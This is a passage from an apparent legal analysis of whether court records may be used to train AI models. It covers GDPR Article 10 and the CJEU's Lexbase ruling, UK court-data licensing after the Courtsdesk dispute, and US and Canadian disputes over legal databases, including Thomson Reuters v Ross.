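Auditors have a reason to want some court records kept out of training data. To find out whether a model predicts sentences less accurately for one group than another, they have to compare its predictions with real sentences from cases it was not trained on. If developers train on every published case, a correct prediction may only mean that the model memorized the case.

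## Lexbase and European law on conviction data

Article 10 of the EU's GDPR protects conviction data even if a judge has read the verdict aloud in open court, and even if a model would never repeat it. The most relevant recent ruling comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. It concerns a Swedish company that published criminal judgments online, not a company that trained a model on them.

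### A conviction from 2011

Lexbase is a paid database in which anyone can search for people and businesses that have faced criminal proceedings in Swedish courts. In January 2011 a court convicted a man identified as ND in the case, and Lexbase's operator, Legal Newsdesk Sweden, put the judgment online. ND asked the company to erase his data, but the judgment stayed available until February 2024, when the company removed it under its own storage policy. ND sued for 300,000 kronor (about €26,000) plus interest, claiming that the company had breached the GDPR.

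Legal Newsdesk answered that the GDPR did not apply to it. Sweden's constitution protects freedom of expression, and the country's press and broadcasting authority can extend that protection to a database by issuing a certificate. Lexbase had such a certificate. Under Swedish law, the GDPR does not apply where it would conflict with this protection. That left ND with defamation law, which offers little help to someone who was in fact convicted, because a publisher has a defence if the information was true and there was good reason to disclose it.

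The district court in Attunda, near Stockholm, sent three questions to the CJEU, which answered them on July 9, 2026, in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can a member state exempt other kinds of expression from the GDPR, beyond journalistic, academic, artistic and literary work? | No |
| Can defamation claims be the only remedy for people whose convictions a company sells online? | No. They can also complain to a regulator, sue under the GDPR and claim compensation |
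| Is selling unedited criminal judgments online a form of journalism? | Only if it meets the Court's test |

Under that test, the publisher's purpose must be to give the public information, opinions or ideas. The publisher must edit or adapt the material, or at least choose it under an editorial policy, and must check the facts and follow the ethical rules of the profession. The CJEU still reads "journalism" broadly. A publisher can charge money or write about convictions and still qualify, and the exemption covers material that a reporter gathers but never uses.

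Lexbase seemed to fail because it did not appear to edit anything and would open its files to anyone who paid. The Court suggested that a database intended exclusively for journalists could be treated differently. According to the law firm Lindahl's commentary, *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability to Restrict the Application*, the Court left the final finding to the court in Attunda, whose judgment the losing side may be able to appeal. Lindahl concludes that a certificate will no longer be enough to avoid the GDPR.

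The CJEU did not decide whether Lexbase had broken Article 10. The Bulgarian government had objected that there were too few facts to tell, and the judges replied that they could define journalism without answering that question. The ruling therefore removes the company's main defence but leaves open what the GDPR requires of it.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 allows the processing of personal data about convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or when EU or national law authorises it and provides "appropriate safeguards" for the people concerned. Only an official authority may keep a comprehensive register of convictions. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Even a private company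 with a strong reason for using conviction data therefore needs a law that permits it.

The CJEU has enforced EU law on conviction data strictly against public bodies. In 2021 it ruled that Latvia could not open its register of drivers' penalty points to anyone who asked, or pass the data to companies for reuse. In 2024, in a Finnish case, it ruled that a court could not give out convictions from its register unless the person asking showed a specific interest in them. Both rulings put privacy ahead of public access to official documents, which is hard to reconcile with the American right to copy court records without giving a reason.

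The Swedish Supreme Court (2025) relied on both when it decided two cases on February 25, 2025. Swedish courts had generally given criminal judgments to anyone who asked, even in large numbers. The requests in these cases came from Siren, a news agency with its own database of verdicts, and Trobar, whose database serves companies that run background checks. The judges held that EU law does not allow courts to release criminal judgments on a large scale when the recipient can then process the data in a database and offer it to others. They noted that judgments also describe victims and witnesses.

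This result was possible because secrecy under Swedish law depends on what the recipient will probably do with a document as well as on what it contains. A request for bulk copies is one sign that an official should check the intended use. The Swedish Supreme Court still ordered the release of the documents, but neither company may publish them or make them searchable in a way that gives the public or paying customers people's names, identity numbers or addresses. In Trobar's case, the court also banned alerts that tell a customer when a particular person appears in a file. Trobar may still use the names in its own news reports.

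Three of the seven judges dissented in Trobar's case. Two of them thought the Latvian ruling was not directly relevant, because freedom of expression had not been at issue in the Latvian case.

These conditions did not concern AI, but they show how a court could release records for training. They control what reaches customers, so a chatbot that recites a defendant's name and address would seem to break them. A developer who accepted records on such terms would be safest masking the names before training, since nobody can guarantee that a model will never repeat them.

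### Training on named criminal judgments

None of these rulings concerned training, so we can only infer whether a company could comply with Article 10 if it downloaded a large collection of European criminal judgments, with the names left in, and trained a general model on them.

1. The company is processing personal data. The GDPR's definition covers collecting and storing data, so the law applies before training begins.
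2. The data falls under Article 10. An extract on the website of the EU's human rights agency, *CJEU Case C-136/17*, records that information about legal proceedings against a person counts as data on offences. A charge on a docket should therefore count, probably even if the case ended in acquittal.
3. Article 10 binds the company. In the same case, *GC, AF, BH, ED v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), usually called *GC and Others*, the CJEU held that the restriction covers every kind of processing and all controllers.
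4. The company can probably find a ground in Article 6, because building a useful model can be a legitimate interest.
5. No official authority controls the processing. A court controls its own website, but not the copy on the company's servers.
6. The company needs a law that authorises the processing, and this is where it probably fails. A law that tells courts to publish judgments does not obviously authorise a company to train on them. The EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining do not help either, because they deal with the rights of authors and publishers. France's law on court data comes closest, but French courts remove the names of private people before releasing decisions.
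7. The exemption for journalism doesn't apply. Nobody edits the judgments or checks the model's answers before users see them. A university might have a better argument, since the GDPR has a similar exemption for academic expression, but the Lexbase ruling gives no test for that.

So the company probably could not comply unless a legislature passed a law for this purpose, with safeguards. Masking names could change the answer at the second step, but only if the masked rulings met the European test for anonymity, which many would not.

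It is less clear whether the collection would also be an illegal "comprehensive register". A file of every conviction in a country looks like one, but the trained model does not, because nobody can use it to list the people convicted.

Article 10 of the GDPR doesn't cover divorces or disputes between neighbours, although Article 9 restricts data about health, ethnicity, religion and sex life, which civil judgments often contain. American dockets about people in the United States may fall outside the GDPR, at least if the developer has no office in Europe.

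A developer might object that it trains models to learn language and law, not to process anyone's convictions. Google made a comparable argument about search, and the CJEU accepted only part of it.

### Search engines and old prosecutions

*GC and Others* began when four people asked Google to remove links that appeared in searches for their names. One link led to reports that a politician had been under judicial investigation, and another to reports that a man had been sentenced for sexual assaults on minors. Google refused, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, declined to act against the company. The four then challenged the CNIL's decision before France's Council of State, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

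Google argued that the special nature of a search engine should exempt it from the rules on sensitive and criminal data. The CJEU disagreed, but it held that the duties apply only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine is responsible for linking to a newspaper article when someone searches for a name, not for what the article says. It therefore has to check a page only after the person named complains, rather than checking billions of pages in advance.

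According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-136/17* (2019), a search engine operator asked to remove a link to an outdated page about an earlier stage of a prosecution must weigh the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time that has passed, the person's role in public life, the public's interest at the time of the request and the consequences for the person. If the person's rights prevail, the operator must remove the link. If they don't, it must still rearrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with pages about the latest outcome at the top.

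A chatbot that searches the web could follow the rule on rearranging results by putting the acquittal in its first sentence, which would help people like the defendant in *Richmond Newspapers*. A chatbot that answers from its weights has no results to rearrange, so its developer could only correct the answer after noticing the problem, as Microsoft did for Bernklau.

### The Board's draft rules on web scraping

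Two days before the Lexbase ruling, the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft covers private companies that scrape the web (copy its pages automatically) to train generative models, and those that train on data someone else has scraped. A developer that downloads a ready-made dataset is therefore responsible for how it uses that dataset.

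The Board treats legitimate interest as the usual legal ground, since a scraper can rarely ask for consent. It also accepts that even a careful scraper will pick up some data about health, religion and other matters that Article 9 protects. For this it borrows from *GC and Others* and offers some relief to a developer who meets four conditions:

- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
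- The developer collects the sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying to avoid it.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the data is there, and so to avoid collecting it.
- The developer does what it can to stop the data from spreading. This includes filtering before collection, deleting what slips through, testing whether anyone can extract it from the model, and monitoring the model's answers.

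In its summary *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*, the law firm Sidley takes this to mean that such processing is not automatically unlawful, provided the developer meets and documents every condition.

The Board does not mention court records, and it wrote its four conditions only for data protected by Article 9. It notes that Article 10 gives conviction data special protection and warns that *GC and Others* is not a general exemption from either article, but it does not say whether the conditions could help a developer who picks up conviction data. They may, because the CJEU's reasoning covered both kinds of data, but a cautious developer could not count on that without guidance from the Board.

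Even if the relief does extend to convictions, it would not help a company that downloads criminal judgments on purpose. The company knows what the files contain, so the collection is neither incidental nor difficult to assess. A developer whose crawler picks up a few judgments among billions of pages is in a better position. This difference seems to reward carelessness, although the Board also tells developers who crawl widely to leave out sites that "structurally contain" sensitive data, such as sites used mainly by minors and sites holding financial or location information. A database of criminal judgments fits that description at least as well.

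The Board recommends official, well-maintained sources such as a government registry because they are more accurate than secondary copies, which favours a court's own website over a site that republishes old judgments. But it also suggests leaving out online registers in which anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details, because the people listed may not realise how accessible this information is. Most defendants know that their trial was public, but a witness or neighbour mentioned in the judgment may not know that it is online.

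The Board expects developers to respect technical signals against scraping, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should not access. A court could use such a file to keep its own copies of judgments out of training data without taking them offline. The Board also suggests filtering out identity numbers by pattern matching, replacing names with placeholders, and removing duplicates. The extraction experiments and the American redaction figures support these measures.

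In the Board's view, the case for legitimate interest is strongest when people have clearly made the information public themselves. That condition fits defendants poorly, and witnesses under subpoena even less well.

The CNIL takes a similar approach to scraping in general. In *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), it explains that the GDPR does not ban scraping as such, but a company must judge each project separately and add safeguards. The CNIL has also called for dedicated legislation. It has treated some scraping as unlawful without a specific law, particularly scraping by authorities looking for offences, and has accepted other scraping, such as scraping to find leaked data, under strict conditions. Legislation would matter most for conviction data, because Article 10 requires a legal framework for processing it.

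### Delisting a name and filtering a model

A post on privacyworld.blog, published by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, raises a serious objection to the Board's use of *GC and Others*. It argues that the CJEU could be flexible with search engines because they can always undo the harm to a particular person by removing a link, and anyone can check that they have done so. A developer cannot remove one person from a trained model, as the Board concedes, and an output filter only stops the model from showing what it has learned. The post concludes that the Board has given developers the same flexibility without the verifiable remedy that justified it, and that a company could pass the legal test by working hard at filters even if the interference with people's privacy stayed the same.

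One reply is that delisting doesn't delete anything either. Like the Italian notes on acquittals, it only stops a search for a person's name from returning the page. If a company runs its own chatbot and blocks answers about a person's spent conviction, a landlord who types in the name gets much the same result as with delisting.

This reply works fairly well for chatbots that a company hosts itself, though users can sometimes get around a filter by rewording the question, and a deleted link is much harder to get around. It fails for models with public weights, because the person named has no single operator to complain to. If the Board keeps the comparison with search engines in its final text, it should limit the comparison to hosted services.

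The same post criticises the Board for conceding that someone who crawls the whole web cannot know what they have collected, then imposing duties that assume they do. That criticism is fair for the web in general but weak for court records, because judgments have case numbers, follow standard formats and often sit on a small number of known websites. A developer can therefore recognise most of them before training.

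### The Digital Omnibus

European law on training data may change before the CJEU hears a case about it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the amendment.

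The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its own position on October 21, 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that the position keeps the present definition, allows AI models to be trained on sensitive data under new safeguards, and clarifies the legal ground for training on personal data. The German journalist Tomas Rudl criticised the Council in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) for opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy.

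The changes White describes concern sensitive data in general, and White mentions no amendment to Article 10. If the final law leaves that article unchanged, a developer could gain a clear right to train on a witness's medical history but still have no clear right to train on the defendant's conviction. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its position, which it had not done when White wrote. An article by Muna Turki, listed on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the package as a proposal on November 17, 2026.

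Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, wrote a 78-page paper in October 2026 warning about these changes. The Swedish law firm Lawgent, which commissioned the paper, summarises his conclusions in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). He argues that the GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it, already strictly limits automated decisions about people. He also sees no justification for the EU AI Act's exemptions for research and pre-market testing. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the narrower definition of personal data but says that attempts to revive it continue, and that adopting it would violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

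Much of Korff's argument concerns decisions that AI systems make about people, not the collection of court records, but his warning about the definition of personal data applies directly to masked rulings. Under a narrower definition, a developer could more easily argue that a judgment with the names removed is not personal data in its hands, even if a reporter with a search agent could identify the parties. If that argument succeeded, the GDPR, including Article 10, would no longer restrict training on the judgment.

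## Courtsdesk and control of court data in England and Wales

Courts can also set conditions when they hand data over, as the Swedish Supreme Court did with Siren and Trobar. England and Wales do this through a licensing system. Anyone may read hearing lists and judgments online but must apply for permission to process them in bulk. The system for hearing lists grew out of a dispute in which ministers accused a company of giving criminal court data to an AI firm.

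### The pilot and the order to delete

In 2020 Courtsdesk, founded by the Irish journalist Enda Leahy, agreed with HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, to run a pilot service for reporters. HMCTS supplied the lists and registers of the magistrates' courts, where criminal cases begin, and Courtsdesk made them searchable. More than 1,500 journalists from 39 media organisations used the service.

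Leahy's *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (2026) reports that the archive grew to 4.8 million records. The archive linked the hearings in each case and flagged 261,525 cases with reporting restrictions, which bar the press from publishing details such as a victim's name. It also showed that HMCTS had failed to publish both a list and a register on 45% of court days, and that magistrates had heard 1.6 million cases without advance notice to the press.

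Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, approved a formal agreement with Courtsdesk in July 2025. While HMCTS was checking the company's documents for a licence, it objected to a test feature that involved an AI firm. On November 19, 2025, HMCTS told Courtsdesk it would stop supplying data and ordered the company to delete everything it held.

Courtsdesk answered with a formal letter threatening judicial review, in which a court decides whether the government acted lawfully. Government lawyers replied that the pilot agreement had expired and the company therefore had no contractual rights. Leahy found this hard to reconcile with the notice, which cited breaches of the same agreement. He says HMCTS had approved the service in writing dozens of times since the agreement expired.

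### Two accounts of the same facts

The dispute reached the House of Commons on February 10, 2026, when the Conservative MP Kieran Mullan asked an urgent question. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Sackman said that Courtsdesk had given an AI company data about at least 700 cases, including defendants' addresses and dates of birth. She said the agreement barred this and that Courtsdesk had accepted it was in breach. Mullan said Courtsdesk had never admitted a breach. Courtsdesk seems to have admitted sending the data but not breaking the agreement.

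In *Law Reporting*, a written answer of February 27, Sackman (2026) added that Courtsdesk had agreed to keep court data for no more than six months. An archive going back to 2020 exceeded that limit, unless HMCTS's later approvals changed the terms.

The Ministry of Justice never reported the matter to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, because its officials advised that it fell below the reporting threshold. The Conservative MP Neil Shastri-Hurst argued that either the breach was serious enough to report or the decision to close Courtsdesk did not make sense. But an agreement can forbid data sharing even when it puts nobody at risk, and a company that breaks such a term can lose its access. Sackman (2026) defended the decision on that ground in *Courtsdesk*. Still, the officials' advice weakens her statement to MPs that Courtsdesk had put vulnerable people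 at risk.

In the House of Lords the next day, Lord Keen, a Conservative, argued that the AI firm was not a "third party" because the GDPR's definition excludes a company that processes data on another's behalf (Hansard (2026)). He was right about the definition, but it doesn't help Courtsdesk much. Ministers said the agreement covered any other company, whatever its legal label. Lord Keen also described the firm's work as sub-processing, and the GDPR requires a processor to get the controller's written authorisation before hiring another processor. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, asked why, if Courtsdesk saw nothing wrong, it had not told the ministry.

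Legal Cheek's *Blow for open justice* (2026) reported warnings that important cases might now go unreported. Ministers answered that journalists could still ask HMCTS for the same information. Journalists could request each document, but a reporter who has to request files one at a time cannot easily find a pattern across thousands of cases. The Justice Committee's *Courtsdesk* (2026), a letter from the chair of the committee of MPs that oversees the ministry, asked whether the government would move the archive to its own platform.

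Compiling court data worries privacy lawyers, but it also made Courtsdesk valuable to the press. The pilot limited who could search the data to try to protect privacy while keeping it useful to journalists.

### The AI company processed the data for a test

No minister said that the AI company had trained a model on the data. Sackman complained that Courtsdesk had put the data "into an AI bot" and that nobody knew what the AI company would do with it. Leahy replied, according to The Journal's *UK's Ministry of Justice orders deletion of court reporting database*, that Courtsdesk had hired the firm to test an idea under a contract that barred the firm from sharing the data or using it to train any AI model. A Conservative peer told the Lords that the test ran in an encrypted environment in the EU that deleted itself every 24 hours.

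The evidence therefore suggests that the AI firm processed the data rather than training models on it, though this evidence comes from Courtsdesk's side. Levitt said the ministry had not seen the contract with the firm.

If Courtsdesk's account is right, no model retained anything about the 700 cases, and a rule excluding court records from training would have changed nothing. The case is better evidence that data released for one group of readers can reach others without the court's knowledge.

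### The reversal and the new data licence

Leahy decided against judicial review because a trial could have cost as much as £150,000, plus the government's costs if Courtsdesk lost. On February 18 he announced that the company would delete the archive the next day, but that evening he reported a letter from government lawyers asking him to wait while they considered Courtsdesk's case. Bristows (2026), the company's solicitors, called this a reversal of the order, and the law firm Wiggin described it as a withdrawal in *Open Justice*. As Leahy described it, though, the letter only asked for a pause. Sackman later met Leahy. In *Law Reporting*, Sackman (2026) said that the service might resume if Courtsdesk could show that it would meet the ministry's data protection requirements.

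On the day of the letter, HMCTS (2026) also invited views on a licence open to several companies. Sackman had told MPs that the old agreement was "too informal, too baggy and too loose". Since April 1, the government's website for hearings has published all criminal court lists, free and without registration. Journalists and lawyers who prove their identity can see more detail.

The new licence opened on July 15. HMCTS (2026) requires anyone who processes the website's information in bulk by machine to have one, and applicants must submit a data protection impact assessment. HMCTS (2026) then gives approved licensees the raw data. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026), a judge chairs the panel that decides applications, and licensees may not let search engines index the data or share it with large language models.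 It is unclear from the summary whether "sharing" would cover a model that a licensee runs on its own servers. It is also unclear whether Courtsdesk has a licence.

### Find Case Law

The National Archives, the government's official archive, publishes judgments separately on a free website called Find Case Law. Its *Open Justice Licence v2.0* allows anyone to copy, republish and sell them, provided they use the current version and take down judgments that the Archives has withdrawn.

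That permission does not cover "computational analysis", which means any programmatic searching in bulk to identify, extract or enrich the contents of judgments. The National Archives' *When you need permission* lists "machine learning or AI training on judgment datasets" as an example. A developer who wants to train on the collection must therefore submit a free application, while a lawyer who downloads judgments one at a time can use them without one.

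The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence* sets out 29 questions and nine principles, which the Ministry of Justice established in 2023. Applicants must explain how they will avoid bias, respect the independence of judges and prevent "jigsaw identification", which means re-identifying people from scattered details. One question is whether they will anonymise individuals before analysing the records, but none of the nine principles requires it.

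| | Judgments | Hearing lists and related data |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor | The National Archives | HMCTS |
| Ordinary term | Five years | Three years |
| Term for high-risk uses | One year | One year, with no release to customers or the public |
| Search engine indexing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Language models | Training allowed with a licence | Sharing forbidden |

The different treatment of language models makes sense, because judgments teach law and hearing lists mostly reveal who stands accused of what.

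The National Archives had granted 34 ordinary licences and six one-year research licences, and refused one application, according to *Find case law licenses*, its undated reply to a freedom of information request. Some licensees planned to train models. Naic, a small company, wanted to fine-tune or train a language model on selected legal data and compare it with general models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya planned to train a lightweight model to extract and classify data, then release the model openly.

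Another licensee, Liga Zakon, described a search product that would show users when the same person appears in different rulings. The Archives licensed it, although this is the sort of compilation that troubled the US Supreme Court in 1989. This suggests that the licensing system does more to regulate how companies use judgments than to keep named people obscure.

None of the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is among the named licensees. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies did not use the site, found the judgments elsewhere, or copied them without asking.

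The developer of a general chatbot might also struggle to get an ordinary licence. On the form, applicants state whether they intend to produce fully automated legal advice, predict decisions for a client, or influence whether someone takes legal action. According to the Law Gazette, HMCTS classes all three as high risk under its own licence, and people already use general chatbots for all of them. If the Archives takes the same view, the developer could get only a one-year research licence, but the trained model would last as long as anyone kept a copy.

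### What a licence can enforce

A licence has some advantages over free reuse. The Archives knows who holds the data and why, and it emails licensees when a court has a judgment taken down, so they can remove it from their data before the next training run.

The National Archives' standard terms, *Re-use of Court Judgments and Tribunal Decisions* (2024), also require licensees to obey court orders that restrict the use of personal data and to stop others from scraping the judgments. If a licensee seriously breaks the terms, the Archives can end the licence and require the licensee to return or erase every copy and certify any erasure.

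These terms suit a legal search engine better than a trained model. Deleting the files does not change the model's weights, which the terms do not mention. A lawyer could argue that a model able to reproduce a judgment contains a copy of it, but the developer could fully remove that copy only by retraining. Licensees must also ensure that their algorithms are "free from bias", which no developer of a general model could honestly promise after the sentencing experiments. When asked how it monitors compliance, the Archives described a register of licences, checks near expiry and the emails about withdrawn judgments, but no audits.

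The licence also excludes personal data. The National Archives' *Public sector re-use* explains that the Archives handles judgments on the courts' behalf only to publish them, so it cannot agree to share personal data. A licensed developer still needs a legal basis to use that data under the UK's version of the GDPR, which kept Article 10's restrictions on conviction data, although the Lexbase ruling does not bind British courts.

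Licensing also lets the state decide who may study its courts. Courtsdesk had spent five years documenting HMCTS's failures when HMCTS cut off its data. Levitt denied any cover-up, and the unauthorised sharing is enough to explain the decision, but HMCTS still had an obvious conflict of interest. A panel chaired by a judge reduces that conflict but does not remove it, especially as HMCTS treats the profiling of judges as high risk. A study like Ash and colleagues' work on American appeal judges could fall into that category if it used hearing data.

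### Judgments on other websites

The Archives can enforce its licence terms against licensees, but it has no agreement with a developer whose crawler finds the same judgments elsewhere. Law firms, newspapers and campaigners republish judgments, as the Open Justice Licence allows, and a general web crawl will collect many of these copies. BAILII, a free legal website and itself a licensee, must block crawlers, but nobody can recall the copies others made earlier.

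The Archives could still rely on Crown copyright, which covers these judgments, but it would first have to discover the copying and then show that no exception applied. The Open Justice Licence leaves those exceptions intact, including one in British law for non-commercial text and data analysis. A developer that trains in the United States would probably argue fair use there. American courts could not adopt this licensing model for their own opinions, because those have no copyright to license, though private suppliers can impose similar limits by contract.

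The system therefore puts most of its burden on developers who apply for a licence. A small company that applies must answer 29 questions and accept the restrictions, while a large one can crawl the open web without applying. A law requiring developers to disclose which court sources they used would narrow that gap, since the Archives could then see who had trained on judgments without a licence.

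Even with that weakness, a licence is better than exclusion for judgments, because it lets models learn the law from an accurate source that courts can correct. The present terms won't protect the people named until they also require licensees to mask private individuals before training and to test, before releasing a model, whether anyone can extract personal details from it. The ban on sharing hearing lists with language models does the public very little harm, since a chatbot can look up tomorrow's list when needed.

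## Westlaw, CanLII and CourtListener: the rules of legal data suppliers

In the United States, most limits on copying court text come from the companies and non-profits that collect it. Some claim copyright in their additions to the judges' words, and others rely on contracts with their users. Of these suppliers, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, has pressed a copyright claim furthest, in its case against the startup Ross Intelligence.

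### What Ross copied

A headnote is an editor's short note stating one point of law from a court opinion. Westlaw puts headnotes above the opinion and links each one to the passage it came from. According to the appeal ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters, include only the facts necessary to the point, and generally follow the court's language. Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes but not in the opinions.

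Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross. Its search engine answered plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million uncopyrighted judicial opinions and generated no text of its own. To train it to match questions with passages, Ross hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

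The headnotes and questions were under seal, so the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, invented an example from a Supreme Court copyright case (FindLaw). In his example, the headnote defines originality as independent creation plus some minimal creativity, and the memo's question is whether originality means that, in almost the same words. The Supreme Court's own sentence makes the same point at greater length.

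Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed early the next year. In February 2025, Bibas, an appeal judge sitting in the District of Delaware, held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Thomson Reuters had claimed 21,787, and Bibas left the rest for trial, the ABA Journal reported. He had started with 2,830 that Ross's own expert considered close to the memo questions, and kept only those where the question was so similar to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

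### The Third Circuit's ruling

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision on September 29, 2026. It was the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

Copyright requires only a small "creative spark". Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves found one in the editors' decisions about which point to cover, which facts to include and how to word the headnote so that it made sense without the opinion. Bibas had been less sure in 2023, when he thought protection depended on how much a headnote overlapped with the opinion.

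Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances, which American courts judge by the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only to train software and had never shown them to customers. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that this made a slight difference but called the use "minimally transformative at best" because the software served a research platform that competed with Westlaw. Ross had advertised directly against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

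Thomson Reuters also argued that the copying had harmed an emerging market in licences for AI training, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). That argument fits poorly with its complaint that Ross had gone to LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, although a company that refuses one developer can still lose licence fees from others.

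Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2. Ross's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court, which takes only a small fraction of the cases it receives.

Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning in *Thomson Reuters* also threatens chatbot developers. Developers can answer that Ross copied one supplier's notes to build a cheaper substitute for that supplier's product, while a general model has thousands of uses. This answer is weaker for legal questions, since people already ask chatbots questions they once needed Westlaw or a lawyer to answer.

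### Who owns a statement of the law?

Nobody in the United States owns the words of a judge's opinion. The Supreme Court held in the nineteenth century that judges cannot claim copyright in what they write as judges. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020) it applied the same reasoning, known as the government edicts doctrine, to legislators. Georgia had tried to stop a non-profit from posting the official annotated edition of the state's laws. A private publisher had drafted the annotations, but for a commission that acted as an arm of the legislature, so the Court treated them as the legislature's work and held that they could not be copyrighted.

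Westlaw's headnotes resemble Georgia's annotations, but Thomson Reuters wrote them for itself. The American National Standards Institute (2025), whose members write technical standards that laws often adopt, told the Third Circuit that the government edicts doctrine does not reach private authors. Library groups, the EFF and Public.Resource.Org argued in a brief hosted by the Library Copyright Alliance (2025) that judicial holdings are not copyrightable, and that the factual nature of headnotes should decide the fair use question.

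Ross's supporters also relied on the merger doctrine. When there are only a few ways to express an idea, the expression merges with the idea and copyright protects neither, as Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* explains. Otherwise the first person to write down an idea could own it. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) argued that this rules out copyright in individual headnotes. The Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit for authors who want their work widely read, also filed a brief supporting Ross. The title of its commentary on the ruling, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), goes on to accuse the court of getting merger wrong and doing "a disservice to fair use".

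The criticism has some merit, because an editor has little room when a sentence must state a rule accurately, in the court's language and within 800 characters. But Bibas had selected the 2,243 headnotes partly because their wording differed from the opinions', so each point could be stated in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's. The merger argument is stronger for the thousands of headnotes still awaiting trial, many of which may track the opinions more closely.

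Under the ruling, copyright keeps developers from copying headnotes, which state the law in the abstract and usually contain little about the people involved. Developers can still copy the opinions, which name the parties and often describe the witnesses. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have used the opinions it already had.

A developer could get around this by having a model write its own short statements of law from the opinions. These summaries would copy nothing from Westlaw and leave out most of the names, but they would also lose much of the judges' reasoning. It is unclear how much law a model would learn from them.

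### CanLII and Caseway

A Canadian dispute raised the question of what a supplier can forbid by contract, but it ended before a court answered it. The Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a non-profit founded by the country's law societies, publishes decisions, legislation and commentary for free. In November 2024 it sued Caseway, a Vancouver startup with a legal chatbot, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. According to Zhang and Wang in *CanLII and Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute*, CanLII alleged that Caseway had systematically copied more than 120 gigabytes and 3.5 million records from its site.

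CanLII claimed copyright infringement and breach of its terms of use. The contract claim matters more for court records, because a contract can restrict the copying of text that the supplier does not own. But a contract binds only people who have agreed to it, and a trial might have tested whether using a program to download pages in bulk counts as agreement.

The two sides settled in March 2026 on confidential terms. BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute* reported that Caseway presented the result as a shift away from fighting technology through litigation, while CanLII said only that each side would move forward independently. Outsiders don't know whether Caseway paid, deleted the records or received a licence, or whether it had trained a model on them. Caseway had launched its chatbot as a tool for fetching, explaining and summarising decisions,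 which a company can do by retrieval, without training a model on them.

Limits on bulk copying can protect the people named in court decisions as well as the supplier's business. CanLII keeps outside search engines from indexing its decisions, so a Google search for a neighbour's name will not normally show that neighbour's divorce. Globe24h, a Romanian website, republished Canadian decisions where Google could index them, then charged people for quick removal. In 2017 the Federal Court of Canada found that it had violated Canadian privacy law. A supplier that let anyone copy its whole database would make such sites easy to create.

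### CourtListener

The Free Law Project takes a more open approach with CourtListener, the main source of court text for the Pile of Law. Under its *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy*, last changed in July 2026, it will generally tell search engines not to index a page if someone named in the case asks, but it will not delete a public document without a court order. If a court orders an expungement or redaction, it generally replaces names with initials or black boxes and adds a note explaining the change.

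A hidden case stays in the database, where lawyers doing legal research can still find it. This preserves a kind of practical obscurity. The Free Law Project has followed this policy or a similar one since 2010. It says it has occasionally been sued for publishing court documents and has never lost.

The Free Law Project also refused to erase a case after its domain registrar passed on a GDPR erasure demand in 2018. Its *Responding to GDPR "Right to Erasure" Requests* explains that the organization operates entirely in the United States, so it does not consider itself subject to European law. Even if it were, it argues, the GDPR has exceptions for free expression and for archives in the public interest. It also says that anyone who wanted privacy should have asked the original court for a seal or a pseudonym.

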